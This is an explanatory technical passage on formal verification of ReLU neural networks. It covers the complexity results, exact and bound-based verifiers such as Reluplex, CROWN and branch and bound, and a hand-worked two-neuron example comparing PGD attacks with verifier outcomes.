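If every input is 0 or 1, the answer is sat exactly when the formula has a solution. But a query can only restrict an input to the range from 0 to 1. When every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues therefore attached a small extra network to each input to exclude the values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that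 this network fails to exclude any of these values. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They note that Katz and colleagues later repaired the flaw in a slightly different way.

To be NP-complete, a problem must also have solutions that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the solution to check. Sälzer and Lange object that the proof does not rule out a counterexample with too many digits to write down. They instead use the list of ReLU states, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving a linear program. They also show that verification is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

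*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a newer translation that avoids the trouble with intermediate values. It uses four ReLUs per clause. When every input is 0 or 1, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so intermediate values can't produce a higher output than 0s and 1s can. A formula with m clauses therefore has a solution exactly when the output can reach m/3.

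This construction also shows that local robustness is hard to verify. The inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within an ℓ∞ distance of ½ from the point where every input is ½. If a classifier's two logits are Soltanalian's output and a constant just below m/3, the classifier is locally robust at that point, with ε = ½, exactly when the formula has no solution.

Such networks do not necessarily become easy to verify when a little noise disturbs their exact weights. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight. He proves that no sound and complete verifier is then fast on average for every starting network, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly. The theorem is about the worst starting network, and he does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

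Visiting every region is slow, but it may be hard to do much better in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied the related question of whether a network's output is ever positive. Enumeration answers this question in time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n measures the network's size, ℓ is the number of layers and d is the number of inputs. The paper shows that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

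### Exact search

Reluplex puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The two may temporarily disagree. Take the toy network with output ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), and the query for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

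1. The network's output must be at least 0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
3. This input equals v, so v becomes 0.5 and the input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5. The second ReLU's output is still 0, as it should be.

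Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex returns sat with v = 0.5 without having split any ReLU. It splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times. It then assumes that the ReLU is active, and if this leads to a contradiction, it backtracks and tries the inactive case.

Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which often fixes the state of further ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the rest. Even so, proving one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks took Reluplex 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours, and it ran out of time on four others. The maximum nesting depth averaged 47 splits, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network.

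Another exact method leaves the search to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable ReLU with input x and output y by adding a variable a for its state:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third conditions force y = 0, and the second requires x ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU doesn't need the variable a, because a single equation describes it.

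Katz and colleagues had tried Gurobi, a commercial solver of this kind, on eight simple queries. It solved three within a second or so and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues made this kind of solver faster than Reluplex, mainly by tightening l and u before the search begins. Their verifier first computes limits with a fast method, then solves linear programs for tighter ones only where a ReLU still appears unstable. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example.

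In an experiment on an MNIST network, loosening these limits made the verifier much slower. With l and u computed over only the perturbation set at ε = 0.1, it took 3.5 seconds per image on average and did not have to search at all for at least half of the images. When Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u over all possible images instead, the average time rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation, and the average number of cases in the search rose from 2 to 650. For one MNIST classifier, they found adversarial examples at this distance for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that the rest have none.

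### Lower bounds on the margin

A verifier can prove robustness without computing the smallest margin, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero is enough. A lower bound of −0.3 is inconclusive, because the smallest margin could be −0.3, in which case an adversarial example exists, or it could be 0.5, in which case none exists and the bound is loose.

The cheapest way to get such a bound is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum of inputs xᵢ that lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lower limit is

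(sum of wᵢ·lᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢ·uᵢ over negative weights) + b

where b is the unit's constant. Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the upper limit, and a ReLU turns the limits l and u into ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

This method's weakness is that it ignores how the units' values are related. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of two units that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each unit ranges from −2 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives their sum a range of −4 to 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which only ranges from −2 to 2. These errors grow from layer to layer.

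A tighter method keeps the units connected through linear constraints and relaxes only the unstable ReLUs. It replaces each one with the smallest triangle that contains its graph between l and u:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Tjeng and colleagues point out that their exact encoding becomes this relaxation, which they credit to Rüdiger Ehlers, when a may take any value from 0 to 1. The whole network then becomes a linear program, with no separate cases to check. But the triangle allows outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. If l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75 for an input of 0, while the ReLU outputs 0.

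CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation, avoids solving a linear program at all. It works backwards from the output, for one wrong class i at a time:

1. Write the lead f_y − f_i as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace the output y of each unstable ReLU with a straight line in its input x. If y has a positive weight, use a line below the ReLU, λx, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. If the weight is negative, use the triangle's upper edge, u(x − l)/(u − l). A stable ReLU needs no approximation.
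3. Each x is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute these sums and repeat step 2 for that layer.
4. Stop at the pixels. The result is a linear function a·x′ + c that never exceeds the lead anywhere in the perturbation set.

The lowest value of this function within ε of x₀ in the ℓ∞ norm is easy to compute:

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

If this number is positive for every wrong class, the network is locally robust at x₀. Goodfellow and colleagues used the last term to calculate the worst change to a linear score. Their attack applies it to the slopes at a single image, which may be misleading further away, whereas CROWN applies it to a line guaranteed to stay below the lead over the whole set. Because the line is written in terms of the pixels, the x₂ terms cancel when CROWN adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, leaving 2x₁.

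Step 2 requires l and u for every ReLU, so the verifier first computes them by running the same procedure on each ReLU's input, starting from the first hidden layer. The slope λ can be any value from 0 to 1, because each gives a line below the ReLU. α-CROWN gives each ReLU its own slope and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin, much as PGD adjusts the pixels to lower the margin. If stopped early, PGD still gives a valid upper bound on the smallest margin, and α-CROWN still gives a valid lower bound.

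### Branch and bound

When the bound is negative, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller cases and bound each of them separately. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe complete verifiers in general as versions of this method, called branch and bound, a view that Rudy Bunel and colleagues set out in 2018. In outline:

```
VERIFY(network, perturbation set):
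    open = { the whole problem, with no ReLU fixed }

    while open is not empty:
        if the time limit has passed: return TIMEOUT

        remove a case C from open
        L = a lower bound on the margin in C
        x = the input at which the relaxed network reaches L

        if L > 0, or C contradicts itself:
            discard C                      # no violation here
        else if x is in the perturbation set
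                and the real network's margin at x is <= 0:
            return COUNTEREXAMPLE x
        else:
            pick a ReLU that is still unstable in C
            add "C with this ReLU active" to open
            add "C with this ReLU inactive" to open

    return PROOF
```

Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive replaces its triangle with a straight line, so the bounds in the two new cases are usually tighter. Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the relaxed network matches the real one, and solving a linear program either gives a positive bound or finds a real counterexample. There are at most 2ⁿ such final cases, so the search always ends given enough time. It is fast only if the verifier can discard most cases while many ReLUs are still unstable.

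The verifier can find a counterexample at any stage, because computing the lower bound also gives an input x at which the relaxed network reaches that bound. If the bound is negative, x is a candidate. The verifier then runs x through the real network, and if the margin there is zero or less, x is an adversarial example and the search ends. This holds even if x doesn't match the ReLU states of the current case, since any violation in the perturbation set answers the query. Verifiers also look for counterexamples with attacks such as PGD, and the pseudocode of De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban has a separate step for this.

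If the real margin at x is positive, the counterexample is spurious. For example, in the triangle with l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxed ReLU can output 0.75 for an input of 0, where the real ReLU outputs 0. The extra 0.75 may be enough to give a wrong class the highest score in the relaxed network, even though the correct class scores highest in the real one. Comparing the two networks at x shows which ReLUs have different outputs. If the verifier splits this ReLU, both new cases require an output of 0 for an input of 0, which rules out this combination. A spurious counterexample is not evidence of robustness, because a real one may exist elsewhere in the set.

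The verifier can split the perturbation set instead of the ReLUs, for example by halving the range of one input. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report that splitting ReLUs is more effective for image networks, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Using splits and conflicts

Fixing a ReLU's state replaces its triangle with a line and also limits which inputs belong to the case, but CROWN doesn't use that limit. Suppose an input v lies between −1 and 1, and CROWN has computed that the margin is at least v + 0.2, which is −0.8 at its lowest. Now consider the case in which a ReLU with input v + 0.1 is active. Only values of v from −0.1 upwards belong to this case, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the case is proven. But CROWN still minimizes over all v from −1 to 1 and gets −0.8.

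β-CROWN brings the limit into the bound by subtracting a multiple of the ReLU's input:

v + 0.2 − β(v + 0.1), with β ≥ 0

In the active case v + 0.1 is never negative, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the line, and a lower bound on the new line also holds for the old one. With β = 1 the new line equals 0.1 for every v, so the verifier can prove the case without checking which inputs belong to it. For an inactive ReLU, β-CROWN adds the multiple instead. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can raise the bound by gradient ascent on β and the slopes λ together.

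β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device in optimisation for moving a constraint into the function being minimised. Using it saves time because the verifier would otherwise have to solve a linear program for each case to account for the limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once.

NeuralSAT also saves work by learning from the cases it has ruled out. It uses the same kind of search as programs that solve problems like 3-SAT, treating the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. One part of the program chooses states, and another uses bounds to check whether a violation is still possible. If not, NeuralSAT looks for the chosen states that rule out a violation and records that they cannot occur together in a counterexample.

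Suppose a verifier has fixed the states of 30 ReLUs and finds that no violation is possible when ReLU 3 is active and ReLU 8 is inactive, whatever the states of the others. It records that pair and skips every combination that contains it, which removes a quarter of all combinations. Ordinary branch and bound doesn't record such pairs, so it could prove the same fact repeatedly in different parts of the search.

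Reluplex has a simpler form of this idea. If it has made eight nested splits and traces a contradiction to the fifth, it can undo the last three immediately instead of trying their other cases. NeuralSAT also applies what it has learned to later branches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' statement that NeuralSAT runs on a wide range of problems without tuning.

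α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and branch and bound, can turn such conflicts into linear constraints. If a₃ and a₈ are 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the conflict in the example becomes a₃ ≤ a₈. Adding this inequality to the relaxed network tightens the bounds everywhere, including those for the original problem before any split. This extension is called BICCOS, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that it reduces how deep the search has to go.

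### Soundness, completeness and the four outcomes

A sound verifier never returns a false proof, and a complete one eventually returns a proof or a counterexample for every query. Each property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that always reports a proof is complete. PGD is also sound in this sense, because it never reports a proof, but it is not complete.

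| Outcome | What it establishes | Can more time change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (unsat) | every input in the perturbation set has a positive margin, if the verifier is sound | no |
| Counterexample (sat) | the returned input violates the property, which anyone can check | no |
| Unknown | nothing, because the method finished without an answer | no, unless the method changes |
| Timeout | nothing, because the search was still running | yes |

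Interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete when used alone, because a negative bound does not show whether a violation exists. Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound are complete. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, although it can settle more queries with a longer limit.

These guarantees assume that the algorithms use exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because computing with exact fractions was too slow, and they concede that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

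### Verifiers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in their report on VNN-COMP 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is still based on bound propagation and branch and bound, and it also uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. It can now split units other than ReLUs, such as units with smooth activation functions, which can't be divided into two exactly linear cases. PyRAT, which came third, represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, a shape in which each unit's value is a centre plus multiples of unknowns shared between units. This preserves some of the relationships between units that interval arithmetic loses.

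Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, discards part of a case when the bounds prove only that part. Its developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the total running time when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable.

Memory is another obstacle on large networks. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes, and bound propagation needs further matrices of coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the memory between two GPUs. The first stores half of each layer's weights on each GPU and assembles a layer only while the verifier needs it. This reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and did not change the bounds. The second also divides the calculation and halves the memory, but their implementation uses interval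 arithmetic for some of the hidden layers. On the deepest MNIST network they tested, this moved the lower bounds by as much as 792. Such bounds are still sound but far too loose to prove anything about an ordinary margin.

Many applications involve a long series of similar queries. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use a verifier to explain a prediction by finding pixels that can change without affecting it, which takes a new query for each pixel or group of pixels. Their program uses the splits from one query as a starting point for the next. Many queries still timed out on an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, so the researchers report the undecided pixels separately instead of counting them among the pixels that matter to the prediction.

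Whether a verifier succeeds also depends on how the network was trained. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that verifiers fail to prove robustness in a reasonable time for networks trained only on adversarial examples, even though attacks rarely fool these networks. Certified training addresses this by using a verifier's bounds in the loss. Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds but works best for certified training, because its bounds change more smoothly as the weights change. The resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images.

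Newer methods combine an attack with a verifier during training. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss from a weighted average of two estimates of the worst lead over each wrong class:

(1 − α)·(lead at the input found by PGD) + α·(lower bound from interval arithmetic)

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The true worst case is at least the interval bound and at most PGD's estimate. A small α favors accuracy, while a large one makes the network easier to verify. De Palma improves the trade-off further by also training the network to match the last hidden layer of a network trained only on adversarial examples. The new network was much easier to verify than the one it was trained to match. However, networks that verifiers can certify remain less accurate than the best networks trained only against attacks.

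## What do attacks and verifiers report on a network small enough to check by hand?

The network in this example has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

logit of A = 1.1,  logit of B = h₁ + h₂

The reference input is (−0.2, 0), and its correct class is A. Both weighted sums equal −0.2 there, so both ReLUs output zero and the network predicts A with a margin of 1.1. Distances are ℓ∞, and the inputs can be any real numbers, so attacks don't need to clip them. The margin at any input is 1.1 − h₁ − h₂, so an adversarial example is an input within ε of the reference input where h₁ + h₂ reaches 1.1.

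### The exact answer

The ReLUs switch state along two diagonal lines, which divide the plane into four regions:

- Neither ReLU is active if x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, and h₁ + h₂ = 0.
- Only h₁ is active if x₂ > |x₁|, and h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂.
- Only h₂ is active if x₂ < −|x₁|, and h₁ + h₂ = x₁ − x₂.
- Both are active if x₁ > |x₂|, and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁.

The sum never falls when x₁ increases or when x₂ moves away from zero. Within the perturbation set it is therefore largest at the corners (ε − 0.2, ε) and (ε − 0.2, −ε). If ε is at least 0.1, one ReLU outputs 2ε − 0.2 at each corner and the other outputs zero, so

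smallest margin = 1.1 − (2ε − 0.2) = 1.3 − 2ε

For a smaller ε, neither ReLU switches on and the margin stays at 1.1. The formula reaches zero at ε = 0.65, which is the robust radius.

### Two lower bounds

Interval arithmetic gives each weighted sum a range from −0.2 − 2ε to −0.2 + 2ε. Each ReLU then outputs at most 2ε − 0.2, and the margin is at least

1.1 − 2(2ε − 0.2) = 1.5 − 4ε

This proves robustness for every ε below 0.375. It fails for larger ε because it assumes both ReLUs can reach their maximum at once, but h₁ does so only at the corner with x₂ = ε, and h₂ only at the corner with x₂ = −ε.

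The triangle relaxation comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. With l = −0.2 − 2ε and u = −0.2 + 2ε, the upper edge of each triangle has slope u/(u − l) = (2ε − 0.2)/(4ε). When we add the upper edges for the two ReLUs, x₂ cancels:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (2ε − 0.2)/(4ε) · (2x₁ + 0.4 + 4ε)

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = ε − 0.2, where the last bracket equals 6ε. The sum is then at most 3ε − 0.3, so the margin is at least 1.4 − 3ε. This proves robustness up to about ε = 0.467. CROWN gives the same bound, and α-CROWN can't improve it, because both ReLUs have negative weights in this margin, so the bound uses only their upper edges.

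When ε is between 0.467 and 0.65, the network is robust, but neither bound proves it. At ε = 0.5, the smallest margin is 0.3, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 and the triangle relaxation gives −0.1.

### A spurious counterexample at ε = 0.5

At this distance x₁ runs from −0.7 to 0.3 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The triangle relaxation reduces to

margin ≥ 0.14 − 0.8x₁

which is lowest at x₁ = 0.3. One input that attains the minimum is (0.3, 0). There the relaxed ReLUs each output 0.6 and the relaxed margin is −0.1. The real ReLUs each output 0.3, so the real margin is 0.5 and the counterexample is spurious.

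Because x₂ doesn't appear in the bound, every input (0.3, x₂) minimises it, and the verifier has to pick one as its candidate. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) sets each input value to its lower limit if its coefficient in the bound is zero or positive, and to its upper limit otherwise. On this network the rule gives (0.3, −0.5). The real margin there is 0.3, so this candidate is spurious too.

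The choice of candidate matters because Li and colleagues use it to decide which ReLU to split next, favouring one whose relaxed output is far from its real output at that point. At (0.3, −0.5) the relaxed h₁ is 0.4 and the real one is 0, while h₂ is 0.8 in both, so the verifier should split h₁. At (0.3, 0) the relaxed and real outputs differ by 0.3 for both ReLUs, so this rule favours neither.

### Splitting the two ReLUs

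Suppose the verifier splits h₁ first. If h₁ is inactive, the sum h₁ + h₂ is just h₂, which is at most 0.8. So the margin is at least 0.3, and the verifier can discard this case.

If h₁ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but h₂ is still relaxed. The bound is now

margin ≥ 0.62 − 1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂

Its lowest value is still −0.1, this time at (0.3, 0.5), where the real margin is 0.3. The verifier therefore has to split h₂ as well. With both ReLUs active, the margin is 1.1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. With only h₁ active, it is 1.1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3. All the cases now have positive bounds, so the network is robust at ε = 0.5. The lowest bound, 0.3, is the exact minimum margin, since the network reaches it at (0.3, 0.5).

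Splitting h₂ first would take the same amount of work, because the network is symmetric. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a two-ReLU example where the order matters. The output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the verifier looks for an output of −0.5 or less. If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so the second is inactive too. The output is then 0, so the verifier can discard that half of the search at once. If the verifier splits the second ReLU first, it can't discard either half, because both contain inputs with an output of −0.5 or less.

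### Proofs without splitting

A tighter relaxation can prove robustness at ε = 0.5 without any splits. The triangles are loose here because they treat each ReLU separately, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this drops the dependencies between units in the same layer. A multi-neuron relaxation limits several ReLUs together. For this network, one such limit is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.8x₁ + 0.56

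The triangles give 0.8x₁ + 0.96, which is higher by 0.4 everywhere. Because h₁ + h₂ is convex, we only need to check the new limit at the four corners of the perturbation set. The sum is 0.8 at both corners with x₁ = 0.3 and 0 at both corners with x₁ = −0.7, equal to the limit each time. The margin is therefore at least 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.3.

Computing joint limits for every group of ReLUs in a large network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few ReLUs, chosen by the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. On MNIST robustness queries, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more queries than the original and took 17 per cent less time.

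Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one ReLU at a time, but they use the limits on each of its inputs instead of only the limits on their weighted sum. In this example, that yields

h₁ ≤ 0.8(x₂ + 0.5)  and  h₂ ≤ 0.8(0.5 − x₂)

These add up to 0.8 whatever x₂ is, so the margin is again at least 0.3.

Another method, from Ehlers, is to assume that a counterexample exists and use that assumption to tighten the limits. A counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.1. The triangles allow this sum to be at most 0.8x₁ + 0.96, so x₁ would have to be at least 0.175. That would raise the lower limit on both weighted sums from −1.2 to −0.325 and leave the upper limit at 0.8. New triangles over this narrower range allow h₁ + h₂ to be at most 0.89, which is below 1.1, so no counterexample exists.

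These shortcuts work here partly because the network has a single hidden layer. In *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) report that even the most precise single-neuron relaxation cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general. Their example is a network that computes the maximum of several numbers. A multi-neuron relaxation can bound this network exactly.

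### Attacks at ε = 0.7

At ε = 0.7 the smallest margin is 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, so adversarial examples exist. They fill two small triangles at the corners (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.7), which together make up 0.5 per cent of the perturbation set. About one random sample in 200 would land in one of these triangles.

When started at the reference input, the fast gradient sign method returns that input unchanged, with its margin of 1.1. Neither ReLU is active there, so small changes to the input do not affect either logit, and the gradients of the margin and the cross-entropy are both zero.

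PGD avoids this problem if its random starting point lies where a ReLU is active. The table shows two runs that lower the margin with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | First run | Margin | Second run | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.3 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.7) | −0.1 |

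The second run finds an adversarial example in three steps. The first run gets stuck because, while both ReLUs are active, raising x₂ adds as much to h₁ as it subtracts from h₂. The gradient therefore points only towards a larger x₁, which is already at its limit of 0.5. Along that edge, the margin stays at 0.1 until x₂ passes 0.5 and h₂ becomes inactive. The margin then falls, reaching zero at x₂ = 0.6.

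Tjeng and colleagues point out that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, meaning the set of starting points from which its steps lead to one. We can measure that set here:

- In 39 per cent of the perturbation set neither ReLU is active, and PGD never moves.
- In 13 per cent both are active, and PGD gets stuck at a margin of 0.1.
- In the other 48 per cent exactly one is active, and PGD reaches an adversarial example if it takes enough steps.

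A single random start therefore fails slightly more than half the time, and ten independent starts all fail about 0.15 per cent of the time.

### The verifier finds the same point

In the case where only h₁ is active, the verifier minimises 1.1 − x₁ − x₂ subject to

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0,  x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0,  −0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5,  −0.7 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7

The solution of this linear program is (0.5, 0.7), with a margin of −0.1, which is the same point the second PGD run found. PGD reached it by following the slope of the same linear function but had to start in the right region, while the verifier includes that region among its cases.

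An attack can also optimise over whole linear regions instead of taking gradient steps, as Croce and Hein (2018) do in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. In 17 of 18 experiments, their attack found closer adversarial examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack, up to 9 per cent closer.

The verifier may not need to reach this case. Before any split, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.7, which every input of the form (0.5, x₂) attains. If the verifier tests (0.5, 0), the real margin is 0.1, so the verifier has to split. If it follows the rule of Li and colleagues, it tests (0.5, −0.7), where the real margin is −0.1, and immediately returns that input as a counterexample.

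With more layers, the verifier may need several rounds of splitting. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two hidden layers in which the first three candidate counterexamples are all spurious. After the first split, the two cases have bounds of −2 and −1.8. If the verifier explores the −2 case first, it finds a real counterexample and saves two bound computations.

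### Results at the two distances

| Method | ε = 0.5 (robust) | ε = 0.7 (not robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact smallest margin | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Interval arithmetic | bound −0.5, unknown | bound −1.3, unknown |
| Triangle relaxation, testing x₂ = 0 | bound −0.1, spurious candidate | bound −0.7, spurious candidate |
| Splitting both ReLUs | proof | counterexample (0.5, 0.7) |
| One gradient step from the reference input | no movement, margin 1.1 | no movement, margin 1.1 |
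| PGD from (0.2, 0.1) | fails, margin 0.5 | fails, margin 0.1 |
| PGD from (0.2, 0.4) | fails, margin 0.3 | counterexample (0.5, 0.7) |

Only splitting determines for both distances, 0.5 and 0.7, whether an adversarial example exists. PGD started from (0.2, 0.1) finds none at either distance, which is correct at 0.5, but it misses one at 0.7. Started from (0.2, 0.4), PGD finds the exact minimum at both distances, but at 0.5 this doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

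### What changes in larger networks

Bounds are usually looser on larger networks. In this example, the true radius is 1.4 times the largest radius that the triangle relaxation can prove. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that complete verifiers usually certify radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than this relaxation does. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best bounds they compared certified less than half the true radius on small MNIST networks. One reason is that the limits on each weighted sum become approximate in later layers, whereas in this example they are exact because the two inputs vary independently.

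The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of unstable ReLUs. In this example, both ReLUs are unstable once ε exceeds 0.1, which gives only four combinations to consider. The MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.5 seconds per image had 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 were unstable on average at ε = 0.1. That allows up to 2¹²¹ combinations, a 37-digit number. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds. A verifier would spend almost all its time on our example starting up, so the example can't show such differences in running time. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 used trivial networks to measure this startup overhead, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

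PGD's 48 per cent success rate is also specific to this network. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's success rate on MNIST networks dropped sharply when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Here it stays close to 48 per cent for every ε between 0.65 and 0.75, even though the adversarial examples almost disappear at the lower end. The zero gradient at the reference input also results from the chosen weights. Attacks on trained networks can run into a similar problem, but *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces it in many of those networks to a loss that has fallen to zero. Correcting for this on one CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy under the single-step attack by 8.71 per cent, but by only 0.87 per cent under PGD.

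## How do verifiers use attacks, and what does each find that the other misses?

Most verifiers begin with an attack. A single counterexample settles a query, and an attack can look for one with a few dozen runs of the network, while a proof may take thousands of bound computations. The usual order is:

1. Attack the whole perturbation set, typically with PGD. If this finds an adversarial example, return it and stop.
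2. Compute a cheap lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, return a proof and stop.
3. Split the problem into cases and bound each one. Run the inputs that minimise the bounds through the real network, in case one of them is a counterexample.
4. Continue until every case has a proof, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Suppose an attack takes 1 second per query, a proof search takes 100 seconds, and the attack finds counterexamples for 300 of 1,000 queries. Attacking first and running proof search on the remaining 700 queries takes 1,000 + 70,000 = 71,000 seconds, compared with 100,000 for proof search alone. If the attack finds no counterexamples, attacking first adds only 1 per cent to the total time.

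Tools differ in how much of this they do. Ladner and colleagues describe a baseline called SuperSimple, which stops after step 2. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tests a fixed number of sampled inputs and then tries a series of increasingly precise approximations, ending with an exact analysis where possible. Agate runs its attack and its proof search in parallel.

The first attack can miss an existing counterexample. On one ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's PGD found nothing, while α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample in 0.36 seconds. Another tool, Bright, took 48.9 seconds on this query but about a third of a second on similar ones. Its quick search probably failed, and the slower splitting then found the counterexample.

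### Attacking again after each split

A verifier can also repeat the attack in every smaller region it creates. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a verifier that does this. Charon runs PGD to find the input x* with the lowest margin it can reach. If the margin at x* is positive, Charon tries to prove the region robust with intervals or zonotopes. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two and starts again on each part.

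The two-ReLU network from the worked example shows how cutting the perturbation set can help an attack. At ε = 0.7, PGD never moves if it starts at the centre of the set, (−0.2, 0), because neither ReLU is active there. If we cut the set along x₂ = 0, the centre of the upper half is (−0.2, 0.35), where one ReLU is active. From there, six steps of 0.1 take PGD to (0.4, 0.7), where the two classes tie, which counts as a violation.

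Cutting also helps the proof, because bounds are tighter over a smaller region. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that should give the answer 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Zonotopes can't prove this for the whole square. After a cut at x₁ = 0.5, zonotopes can prove it for the left half but not the right. A second cut, at x₂ = 0.42, divides the right half into two parts, one provable with intervals and the other with zonotopes.

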